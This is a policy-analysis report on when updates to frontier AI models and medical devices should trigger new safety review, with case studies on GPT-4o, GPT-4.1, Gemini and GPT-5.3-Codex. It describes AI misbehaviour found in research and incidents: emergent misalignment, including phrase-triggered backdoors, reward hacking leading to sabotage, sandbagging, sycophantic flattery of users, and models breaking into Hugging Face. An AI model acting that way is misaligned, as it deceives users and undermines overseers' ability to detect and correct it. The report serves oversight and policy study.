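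OpenAI publishes more than a narrow reading of the law would require. It issues addenda and updated system cards even for fairly modest releases, such as the October updates to Luna. But it could stop publishing the documents that no rule requires, and outsiders can't tell which ones it considers mandatory.

Letting developers define the phrase has some advantages. Legislators would have struggled to write a definition that suited every kind of update. SB 53 also imposes civil penalties on large developers that do not comply with their own frameworks, so one that publishes a precise test can be penalized for ignoring it. But this rewards vagueness, because the state's Attorney General would find it much harder to prove that a company had broken a vague promise.

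No California regulator can easily fix this. Earlier drafts would have let the Attorney General revise some of the law's definitions, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* (2025) explains. Under the final version, the state's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the Legislature.

The duty to publish a transparency report also does not require any testing. The report summarises the assessments that the developer's own framework called for, so if the framework required little testing of updates, the report would contain little. Internal use of a model does not trigger the duty. Instead, large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

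### New York from January 2027

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, but complained that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that she signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and that it will take effect on January 1, 2027.

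New York's amended RAISE Act will, like California's law, require a transparency report for a new or substantially modified frontier model, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A developer will have to explain in its framework when it considers a model modified enough to need a report. A company that has written this explanation for California can presumably use it in New York.

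But New York may eventually make the phrase more precise. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, the act creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services that can adopt rules to implement it. The office could, for instance, list changes that always require a report. Since developers generally release the same model throughout the United States, a clear rule in New York would probably influence what they publish everywhere.

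The state is already preparing to enforce the law. The new office has opened registration for large developers, who must register by January 1, and on November 17 Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI enforcement unit (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026)).

### The unpublished federal framework

The federal government has its own arrangement for seeing powerful models before their release, but it has not published the rules. President Trump ordered it on June 2, 2026, in Executive Order 14409. The order directed national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities (Reddy, 2026, *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*). Developers could then voluntarily ask whether an unreleased model qualified for the scheme. The developer of a qualifying model, termed a "covered frontier model" in the order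 (Frazier, Lawfare), could give the government early access.

An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days for review before release. The signed version allows 30 and expressly states that it creates no mandate, according to Just Security. The administration finalised the framework in August but did not release it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). The framework reportedly leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download (Axios, *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

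Critics doubt that the arrangement is voluntary, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls it voluntary "in name only". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reports that by late June the government had revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable because of security fears and was apparently limiting GPT-5.6 to a small set of US companies. Anthropic's models returned on July 1. The government had thus intervened against a model already on sale, before it had finalised a framework for unreleased ones.

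No public document establishes whether the framework covers updates. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that even the question of which models it covers was still open in mid-October. The order's reference to unreleased models could easily include a successor with a new name, such as GPT-6.2 Astra. It is less clear whether the reference includes a fine-tuned version that a developer quietly substitutes for a model already on sale.

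The classified benchmark could in principle apply to both new models and updates, since it measures what a model can do, whatever its developer calls it. But under the order, the developer asks whether a model qualifies, and it might not think to ask about a routine update. If the framework covers every update, a 30-day review would have taken up about two-fifths of the time between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. If it covers only new models, a developer could submit a model for review, release it, and then greatly improve its hacking ability without asking the government again.

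## How large a change is, and compared with what

A rule that requires fresh review after a "significant" or "material" change needs a way to measure the change and an earlier version to compare against. The software-repair update discussed in the last two sections added 3% to the model's training computation and one point to its general score, but it raised the number of test networks the model could take over from 6 to 24 out of 50. A reviewer who saw only one of these figures could easily reach the wrong decision.

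### Effective compute

Effective compute counts gains in algorithmic efficiency as well as training computation. If a better training method gets as much from one arithmetic operation as the old method got from three, efficiency has tripled. In an example from Anthropic's current policy, three times the computation and three times the efficiency make a ninefold increase in effective compute. The factors multiply because the developer runs three times as many operations and each achieves as much as three did before. Yearly increases also multiply, so if a normal year brings a ninefold increase, two years' progress in one year brings an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

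A developer can count the operations used in training, but it has to infer gains in efficiency from results. Anthropic's 2025 policy therefore defined effective compute by performance. Effective compute has risen by a factor of K if the new model does as well on the relevant tasks as the baseline would have with K times its training computation. To estimate K, a developer can train several models of different sizes with the old method, plot their scores against computation, and find the point on the curve that matches the new model's score.

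Such estimates are rough. Suppose a developer uses 1.5 times as much computation as before and believes that efficiency has improved by a factor of 2 to 3. Effective compute is then 3 to 4.5 times its earlier level, so the developer can't tell whether a rule requiring new tests at a fourfold increase applies. The estimate also depends on the choice of tasks, since a model trained on extra code will have gained more on coding than on biology. Anthropic planned to use a weighted mix of data from fields such as coding and science, but it called the method an open research question and said it might replace the metric.

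Measuring how well a model predicts scientific or technical text is most useful early in training. A half-trained model may do badly on a realistic hacking test just because developers haven't yet taught it to follow instructions, but they can already measure its predictions of such text. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends this measure as an early indicator.

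### Gains that need little or no retraining

Anthropic's definition applied to pretrained models, so it excluded later improvements such as fine-tuning, better prompts or a better scaffold (a program around the model that gives it tools, stores its notes and lets it try again). The company's policy used a time limit to cover these improvements because Anthropic had no metric for their effect.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed measuring an improvement by its "compute-equivalent gain". This is an estimate of how much more training computation a model would have needed to reach the same score without the improvement. If it would have needed five times as much, the gain is 5. The table gives four of the paper's estimates for techniques of the time.

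| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on tests of facts, maths and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| An agent scaffold that learns from failed attempts | Over 10 on a coding test | None | About 80 times |
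| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a maths test | About 0.05% | 200 times |

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and they had little confidence in any single estimate. The gains also apply only to particular tests. One kind of fine-tuning improved instruction following as much as increasing training computation more than 3,900 times would, but it gave no improvement on many other language tests. Multiplying these estimates by a ninefold gain in effective compute would therefore not give the model's overall improvement. The estimates do show that a change that uses less than 1% of the original training computation can matter as much as a much larger training run.

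The models in that survey are now old, but the problem has since grown. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* compares it with GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, and estimates that its gain on a test of advanced science questions matches what about 9 times the training computation would have produced. Across three maths and science tests and several pairs of models, the estimates range from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10. The reasoning models probably took less than 20% more computation to train, so a trigger based on operations alone would have recorded at most a 1.2-fold change.

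Epoch AI acknowledges that it had little data and had to guess which older model each reasoning model came from. About a tenth of the benchmarks it examined showed essentially no improvement. Its figures for Anthropic's models suggest that roughly half the gain came from training and half from letting the model think longer. A developer can increase the thinking time again after release without changing the model.

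In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested six models on software engineering, maths, medicine and expert knowledge. They also included earlier results on hacking from an overlapping set of ten models. They gave each model far more tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) than usual and let it submit up to 999 answers to a task. In one version of the experiment, they told the model whether each answer was right, while in the other they told it only that the answer had been saved.

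The larger token budgets raised scores substantially in several fields, and newer models generally reached higher scores with them. The effect was especially large in hacking. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates how long a task can be, in hours of skilled human work, before a model's chance of completing it falls below 80%. For the best models at the time, that length was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished with a budget under 30 million tokens.

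Holding either the model or the token budget fixed separates their effects. On the same 32-step attack, AISI gave every model 10 million tokens, and the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens increased the steps completed by as much as 59%. Most of the progress over those 18 months therefore came from better models, but a larger budget alone could still produce an increase that many people would attribute to a new release.

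Newer models make better use of extra tokens, so a test with a small token budget understates their lead over older ones. AISI found that the upward trend in hacking ability over the previous year was about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. McFadyen and colleagues therefore recommend comparing successive models across the same wide range of budgets.

Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, analysed published scores and found diminishing returns from extra thinking in every period. Models with more training also scored higher at any given token budget. On the science test that Epoch AI used, models trained with about 10^24 operations needed 1.6 million tokens to match what models trained with ten times as much computation achieved with 111,300, a difference of about 14 times. (The post gives the trade-off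 as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be 25 times.) AISI saw no such levelling off in its network attacks, probably because an attacker can see whether a break-in has worked and try something else, while a model answering an exam question usually cannot check its answer. In AISI's medical test, every model stopped improving within the usual budget.

It can be hard to tell which part of a product caused a gain. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) kept the model the same and changed the scaffold. In one set of puzzle games, the scaffolds with higher average scores also cost more to run, so extra thinking may explain part of the improvement. But an agent that gets further in a game also has more to do, which raises the cost. Someone deciding whether to retest the product does not need to know what caused the gain, since users get the combined effect.

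### Whether a higher score is a real gain

Developers usually look for a change in ability by running the same test on the old and new versions. Suppose a test has 500 questions, and the old version answers 350 correctly (70%) and the new one 375 (75%). If the two results came from independent samples of questions, the standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, would be about 2.8 percentage points. The five-point rise is then about 1.8 standard errors. Researchers conventionally require at least about 2, so many would report no significant improvement.

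But both versions answered the same 500 questions, so the developer can compare them question by question. Only the questions that one version got right and the other got wrong are evidence of which is better.

| | New version gains | New version loses | Net gain | Standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two versions often differ | 113 questions | 88 questions | 25 | 1.8 |
| The two versions usually agree | 45 questions | 20 questions | 25 | 3.1 |

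In the first row, the versions agree no more often than two unrelated models with the same scores would, so the paired comparison gives the same 1.8 as before. In the second row, the net gain is the same but clearer, because the versions differ on far fewer questions. The standard error for paired results is roughly the square root of the number of questions on which the versions differ. In the second row that is about 8, and the net gain of 25 divided by 8 is 3.1. An update to an existing model will often look more like the second row.

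A paired comparison also shows what an update has made worse. AISI notes that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the set of tests, even as their average scores rise. A customer who relies on one of those tasks can be worse off with the newer model despite its higher average.

A finding of "no significant improvement" is a poor reason to skip a review. In the unpaired calculation, the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about -0.5 to 10.5 points, so the developer has not shown that the model stayed the same and cannot rule out a gain of ten points. A safer rule would set the largest gain for which the old review would still be valid, and require a fresh review unless the whole interval lies below that limit. The pass marks in the invented X-ray plan follow the same reasoning.

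How large a capability gain is acceptable depends on how close the model already is to a danger threshold. The Frontier Model Forum explains that a modest gain may be acceptable when a model is far from a threshold, because it would still be far away even if the measurement were badly off. A small gain may matter when the model is close. Many developers may therefore also set a size of improvement, or a period of time, after which they run fuller tests, however far away the threshold seems.

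None of this helps if the testers treated the two versions differently. A new version may score higher because it has better prompts or because the test questions leaked into its training data. It may score lower because it refuses to answer or deliberately underperforms. The Forum recommends checking for all of these. Running each question several times reduces the noise from a model's varying answers, but it does not make 500 questions more representative of the work people will give the model.

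### What an average leaves out

A small test of the relevant skill can detect a jump that a large general test misses. In the software-repair example, the general score rose from 80 to 81. On a 500-question test, treating the results as independent samples, that is about 0.4 standard errors, too small to distinguish from chance. The rise from 6 networks to 24, out of only 50, is about 4.3 standard errors.

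Averages hide such jumps because a dangerous skill may account for very few of the questions. If 10 of the 500 concern breaking into computers, a model that goes from failing all 10 to passing them all gains only two points, and a small decline elsewhere could cancel that out. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that models with similar general scores can differ in narrow fields relevant to risk. It adds that some new abilities, such as operating a computer, may need separate assessment even in a model that does worse on traditional tests.

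Testing many skills separately makes false alarms more likely. If a developer checks 20 unrelated skills and treats any change significant at the usual 5% level as a warning, it has about a 64% chance of at least one false alarm when nothing has changed. That would be a serious problem if each alarm stopped a release. If an alarm only leads to a second, larger test of the skill in question, the extra work is modest and the developer is much less likely to miss a real jump.

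A test also stops measuring improvement well when models get nearly everything right. If the old version scores 98%, a new one can gain at most two points, however much better it is. Without a cap of 2.5 million tokens, models succeeded so often on AISI's shorter hacking tasks that AISI could not calculate how long a task they could handle. The cap keeps the results comparable over time, which makes it a reasonable compromise for tracking a trend. But it also makes the models look weaker than they are, so the capped results are a bad basis for deciding whether a model is safe to release.

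The usual remedy is a harder test. But a score on a new test means little by itself, so the developer also has to run the old version on it, which requires a working copy. An outside evaluator may be unable to do this once the developer withdraws the old model.

### When behaviour changes and ability does not

An update can also change how a model uses the abilities it already has. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies it with an undisclosed security flaw. On eight selected questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time. These included harmful advice and statements that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. The rate was lower on a broader set of questions, so 20% is not an estimate for everyday use.

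The control experiments suggest that the apparent intention behind the code mattered more than the flaws. When the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a security class, the effect disappeared. In another version, the examples contained flawed code only when the request included a particular phrase. The resulting model gave misaligned answers only when that phrase was present, so a tester who did not know the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

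In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous tips on extreme sports. It appeared in three model families, including a model with only half a billion parameters.

Even a developer that would never train a model on such material could plausibly reward cheating by accident. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) describes an experiment closer to ordinary development. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real Anthropic coding exercises in which cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to cooperate with malicious users and attempt sabotage. The setting was still partly artificial, because the researchers supplied the information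 and chose exercises they knew were vulnerable.

A capability trigger would not detect any of this, because fine-tuning on a few thousand examples adds almost nothing to effective compute and does not need to make the model better at anything. The European Code of Practice is broader because it counts a material change in a model's tendencies as a reason for a new assessment, but the provider still has to discover the change.

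Finding rare behaviour takes many more trials than finding a common skill. If a model misbehaves in 1 answer in 5, a tester will notice almost at once. If it misbehaves in 1 answer in 1,000, a test with 500 answers has about a 61% chance of finding no cases, yet a service that gives a million answers a day would produce about a thousand bad ones. A clean result on 500 answers is compatible with a rate as high as about 0.6%, and a developer that reports such a result should report that limit too.

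### Which earlier version counts

The size of a change also depends on which version it is measured from. Suppose a developer must run full tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute. After fully testing one version, it releases five updates, each with 1.35 times the effective compute of the release before. Relative to the tested version, the increases are 1.35, 1.82, 2.46, 3.32 and 4.48 times. The fifth update therefore requires full tests if the developer compares it with the tested version, but not if it compares it with the previous release.

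Small losses accumulate in the same way. If a model follows a safety rule in 90% of 500 test cases and each update lowers that rate by one point, each drop is about half a standard error and looks like chance. After five updates the rate is 85%, about 2.4 standard errors below the original.

The FDA, Google and Anthropic all avoid comparing only with the previous release, but they fix the earlier version differently.

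| | Earlier version used for comparison | What replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| FDA | The device as last cleared | A new clearance |
| Google | The last version that had a full critical capability assessment | Another full assessment |
| Anthropic, 2025 policy | The last model that had a comprehensive assessment | Another comprehensive assessment |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | All models whose relevant risks it has publicly analysed | Any further public analysis of those risks |

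The FDA also asks manufacturers to consider simultaneous changes both separately and together. When the combined effect of several changes requires a new 510(k), the filing should describe any earlier changes that did not require a filing on their own but affected something the first filing covered. This lets the FDA see how the device changed from the old baseline to the new one. At Google, a version that has been only lightly tested does not become the new standard.

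Anthropic's current rule is looser, because an analysis in a system card is enough to move the baseline for separate analyses between Risk Reports, and it can be much less thorough than a Risk Report. A series of modest releases, each with a short analysis, could add up to a large change since the last thorough assessment without triggering a separate one. The regular Risk Reports usefully limit this drift to between three and six months, but that limit depends on time rather than on how much the models have changed.

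A well-chosen baseline can become out of date, because tools and prompts improve after the original test. Suppose the old version of the software-repair model took over 6 of the 50 networks when the developer first assessed it, and the new version takes over 24 with this year's tools. The developer reruns the old version with the same tools, and it now takes over 20. The update accounts for only 4 of the 18 extra networks. The other 14 come from better tools, so the version already on sale is far more dangerous than its assessment indicates. The developer needs the rerun to judge the update and the original result to judge whether its safety case still holds.

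A baseline can also differ slightly from the version that was tested. Testing takes time, so some developers are exploring whether they can assess an earlier snapshot of a model and use automated tests to confirm that later changes stay within set limits. The Frontier Model Forum does not yet consider these methods reliable and says developers leave a margin for changes between snapshots. If a company then treats the released model as fully tested, it will compare the next version with one that nobody fully assessed.

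### How a chain of equivalent devices can change the task

The FDA's fixed baseline applies when a manufacturer changes its own device. For a device new to the market, the manufacturer chooses a predicate, which the FDA may have cleared because it resembled a still older device. This chain of comparisons can span several companies and many years. The FDA points out that the two comparisons are different, and only the first is tied to a single version.

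Muehlematter and colleagues (2023) traced these chains in *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices and their 510(k) predicate networks*. More than a third of the AI devices they studied, all cleared between 2019 and 2021, descended directly from devices without AI. The task the AI performed often changed along the chain, especially in radiology, and they considered this a safety concern.

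This can happen because resemblance does not carry over from one end of a chain to the other. Imagine a program that measures a structure after a doctor has outlined it on a scan. The next program draws the outline itself, and the one after that also points out structures with an unusual shape. Each is fairly similar to the one before, but the third influences what the doctor looks for, which the first never did. Performance can drift too. If reviewers accepted each new device with a sensitivity two points below its predicate's, a chain that began at 94% would reach 84% after five steps. (The FDA has no general two-point allowance, so this shows only how the arithmetic works.)

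The FDA reviewed every device in the chain, whereas the five small model updates in the earlier example might have had no outside review. So a changed task does not prove that a device is unsafe, but a long list of cleared predecessors is weak evidence of safety for a device that does something they did not do. Reviewers could reduce the problem by also comparing each new device with the earliest one in its chain that performed the same task. If no earlier device performed it, reviewers would have to rely on the new device's own test results.

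## Updates that escaped a fresh review

Outsiders rarely learn how a maker decided that a change needed no fresh review. In the six cases below, they found out through an FDA inspection, user complaints, or questions from journalists and campaigners.

### A heart monitor marketed for sicker patients

iRhythm, a company based in San Francisco, makes the Zio AT, a patch that records a patient's heartbeat and sends abnormal rhythms to a monitoring centre. The FDA had cleared it for long-term monitoring of adults outside critical care, who do not need real-time reports. iRhythm altered the hardware and firmware, and in September 2019 it adjusted an algorithm to improve its performance. Its marketing also offered "near real-time monitoring" for "high-risk patients".

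FDA's *iRhythm Technologies, Inc. MARCS-CMS 643474* (2023), a warning letter dated May 25, cites both grounds for a new 510(k). The marketing described high-risk patients, who counted as a new group because they are more likely to have a life-threatening arrhythmia that needs prompt treatment. The changed algorithm might also miss arrhythmias or detect them wrongly, so iRhythm needed data from patients to show that it still worked.

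iRhythm had concluded that nothing in the algorithm change "would significantly affect any clinical outcome". After the inspection, it offered to remove "high-risk" from its labeling and to replace "near real-time monitoring" with "near real time cardiac event monitoring". The FDA rejected this because the new phrase still implied timely warnings of life-threatening arrhythmias.

The marketing made an existing limit of the device more dangerous. The patch could transmit only 100 events triggered by the patient and 500 detected automatically. After that, the doctor learned of new events only from the final report. That delay may be tolerable when the patch is used as a long-term recorder, but not when a doctor expects an immediate warning. The FDA found complaints about the limit going back to 2019, including two that involved deaths, though it did not establish that an earlier warning would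 have saved either patient. In one complaint recorded by FDA inspectors, a customer reported that a patient had died and that nobody had immediately told the prescribing account about the dangerous rhythm. iRhythm replied that the limit was part of the design, not a defect, and that it notified doctors when a patient approached the limit and offered a replacement patch.

MassDevice's *iRhythm has an FDA warning letter over Zio AT quality systems* reports that iRhythm said it took the matter "very seriously", would respond on time and would "work diligently to address the FDA's concerns". The letter did not directly restrict production or sales, according to Bloomberg Law's *IRhythm Receives FDA Warning Letter After Inspection* (2023). In 2024 iRhythm obtained 510(k) clearances for the Zio AT, including one for design changes it had originally handled through letters to file.

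The manufacturer's own judgement of what was "significant" was the part of the trigger that failed. The inspection began in July 2022, almost three years after the algorithm change.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the model became noticeably more eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI published accounts of the problem on April 29 and May 2. The update had combined several changes, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check.

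No regulator had to approve the update, and OpenAI's framework covered gains in capability, not flattery. OpenAI reviewed the update through its ordinary launch process, which included automated tests, hands-on checks by experienced staff, safety tests and a trial with a small number of users.

OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the users in the trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not specifically report flattery. OpenAI also had no launch test for flattery. It weighed the testers' impressions against the favourable results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

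OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28. It promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch even when a model's metrics are good. It also planned to test for flattery, give more weight to hands-on checks, let some users try updates early and announce even subtle changes.

The review took place, but it measured whether people liked the answers, which was the wrong property. People often like being flattered, so a trial like this can count flattery as an improvement. The new training reward had the same weakness, which made the trial poorly suited to catching the problem the reward had helped cause.

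### GPT-4.1, "not a frontier model"

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on April 14, 2025. On a standard test of fixing real software bugs, it scored 54.6%, compared with 33.2% for GPT-4o. It could also take in about a million tokens at once, roughly eight times as many as GPT-4o.

A day later, OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework. In passages quoted in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the framework promises to test "every frontier model" OpenAI plans to release and to publish results for "major deployments". AI Lab Watch welcomed the broad scope of testing but thought the information OpenAI was already publishing about its tests was inadequate.

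When asked why GPT-4.1 had no system card, OpenAI said the model was not a frontier model, so it would not get a separate one. When GPT-4.1 came to ChatGPT in May, Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, argued that it did not introduce new ways of interacting with a model and was not more intelligent than o3, OpenAI's strongest reasoning model. He said its safety considerations were therefore substantial but different from those of a frontier model. OpenAI published some of its safety results on a new web page covering several models.

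Nothing further came of the dispute. OpenAI retired GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.3-Codex*.

Heidecke's argument is reasonable for the most severe risks, and Anthropic later made a similar one for Opus 5. But OpenAI released o3 two days after GPT-4.1, so the public could not have checked the comparison at launch. The argument also does not help a company that replaced GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 and wanted to know how its product's behaviour had changed. The trigger failed because it depended on the undefined word "frontier". OpenAI applied the word by comparing GPT-4.1 with its strongest model rather than the model customers were replacing.

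### Gemini 2.5 Pro, released as "experimental"

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 as an experimental model and claimed it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". It did not publish a model card at the time.

*Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) describes the voluntary promises that set the relevant trigger. At the White House in July 2023, Google agreed to publish a report on every major public release more powerful than the current state of the art. Each report was to cover safety tests, significant limitations and the results of adversarial testing. Google made similar promises under a G7 code of conduct that October and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. In Seoul, it also agreed to explain how, if at all, outsiders, including governments, took part in assessing its models' risks.

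Google replied that the model had undergone "pre-release testing", including internal development evaluations and "assurance evaluations", and that a report with more safety information and model cards was "forthcoming". Nolan and Kahn first received that statement on April 2. A week later, Google still had not published a card or answered their questions about whether the British or American government institutes had evaluated the model. Separately, Google said it used experimental releases to gather feedback and would publish a card when the model became generally available.

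The card appeared in mid-April, about three weeks after the launch and before general availability. Critics said it lacked detail. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, had already argued that companies that couldn't keep such basic promises were releasing models too quickly.

Google seems to have defeated the purpose of its White House promise, even if a late card arguably satisfied the wording. The promise, as Nolan and Kahn quote it, sets no deadline, and Google never agreed to have an outsider approve the report before a launch. But the promise covers public releases without exempting experimental ones, and people were already using the model. A report on whether a model is fit for release is also much less useful if it arrives weeks after the release.

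This dispute was about when Google published its review, since nobody showed that it had skipped the tests. The promises did not specify when a report was due, so Google could tie the card to a later release stage that it defined itself. Other companies had similar delays. Earlier that year, OpenAI published the system card for Deep Research weeks after the initial release.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing safeguards

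GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, combined the coding ability of GPT-5.2-Codex with the reasoning and professional knowledge of GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that it passed 80% of a set of simulated network attacks, compared with 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex. Its results on two other cyber tests were about the same as its predecessor's, but it was the first model to meet OpenAI's thresholds on all three tests. OpenAI was not certain that the model had High cyber ability but could not rule it out, so it treated the model as High as a precaution.

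Under OpenAI's framework, that High classification for cyber ability requires safeguards against misuse before external release and safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment". The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not put the misalignment safeguards in place (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). Because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, the group argued that OpenAI had also broken California law.

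OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". It called the framework's wording ambiguous and the Midas Project's interpretation wrong. It said it meant to require the extra safeguards only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had completed the full testing and governance process and had not shown such autonomy. It based the conclusion about autonomy on substitute tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. It had explained its interpretation in the system card and promised to clarify the wording in future versions of the framework.

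The text offers some support for both sides. In OpenAI's table of risks and safeguards, the phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the column describing the risk. The next column lists the required safeguards and includes those against misalignment without mentioning autonomy. The requirement is clear on its own and supports the watchdog, but it could plausibly carry the condition OpenAI describes when read with the risk it is meant to address. AI Lab Watch noticed this ambiguity before OpenAI had this release to defend. When the framework came out in April 2025, AI Lab Watch suggested in a footnote that the safeguards might apply only to models with long-range autonomy, adding, "it's not clear".

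But OpenAI could have resolved the ambiguity before the release, as the Midas Project pointed out. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, did not think the wording was ambiguous. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler agreed with him, according to Gallagher's article on the Midas Project's findings, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

Even if OpenAI's interpretation is correct, its evidence that the model lacked autonomy was weak. The system card acknowledges that OpenAI had no robust tests or thresholds for long-range autonomy, and it describes the network attacks as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy". A US government institute that tested the model found that it kept making progress after tens of hours of analysis. None of this proves that the model could have sabotaged OpenAI's research by itself, and sabotage would also have required an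 inclination to do it. But OpenAI assumed the model had too little autonomy to matter, even though it could not measure autonomy properly, whereas it assumed the model had High cyber ability because it could not rule that out.

OpenAI was already monitoring internal use of the model and took the results as a sign that the model had a low tendency towards misalignment. But it reviewed the activity only afterwards, which it acknowledged would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal use.

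The California Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no ruling on the allegation appears to have been published. The argument resumed after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, argued that those models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). OpenAI did not answer specific questions about whether the models had reached the Critical level. It called the incident "unprecedented" and promised a technical report after a review with external advisers.

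In November, California sued OpenAI over the July attack. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company failed to follow its internal policies, but its claims fall under the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, so a judgment might not resolve the February dispute.

Two parts of this trigger failed. The framework stated its autonomy condition separately from the requirement it was meant to limit, and OpenAI had no reliable way to test whether a model met the condition.

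### Deep Think and the unannounced model

A similar dispute began a week after the release of GPT-5.3-Codex. On February 12, 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model uses more computation on hard problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. Critics compared this with Gemini 3 Pro's 31.1%, which overstates the improvement because the update replaced the previous version of Deep Think.

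Google's framework could call for a new evaluation after a material gain in performance. Gallagher reports that Google first told the Midas Project that the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied to Deep Think because it was running on that model. Google later added that it had "conducted additional safety evaluations that confirm that the model was safe to launch". According to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Google corrected its first statement but maintained that the framework did not technically require new tests.

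On February 19 Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and it emerged that the updated Deep Think had already been running on it. For a week, people had apparently been using an unannounced model while Google referred them to the previous model's evaluation. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), reports a full evaluation that focused on Deep Think. The model had not reached any of Google's critical capability levels. In cybersecurity it had reached the lower alert threshold, as Gemini 3 Pro had, and Deep Think performed considerably worse than the ordinary mode once Google accounted for its cost.

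Before the new model became known, Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, had defended Google by arguing that anyone willing to pay for more computation could already get similar results from existing models. Developers should therefore test each model with a large budget from the start, so that a mode like Deep Think would add little risk. This is good advice and fits AISI's findings on token budgets. But *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* objects that a scaffold better than outsiders can build needs its own tests, and that even an ordinary scaffold makes the extra ability easier for criminals to use. Brown's defence also depended on the underlying model being the same. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% on the reasoning test without Deep Think, so much of the gain probably came from the new model.

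Google's tests eventually supported its decision to release the update. The failure was in identifying the baseline. Outsiders did not know which model they were using, so they could not tell whether the old evaluation covered it.

### Labels, tests and clauses

In three of the six cases, a label helped the developer explain why it had not published a new safety report at launch. The labels were "experimental", "not a frontier model" and "Deep Think", and the public could learn little from them about how far the product had changed. A developer can choose such a label for good reasons and still benefit from it. A trigger based on public availability would be harder to avoid, since a model that millions of people can use carries the same risks under any label.

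The GPT-4o update shows that a company can review an update and still miss the change that matters. Testers felt uneasy about it, but they had no score to weigh against the favourable results. Without giving every tester a veto, a launch process could require someone to investigate such concerns before release.

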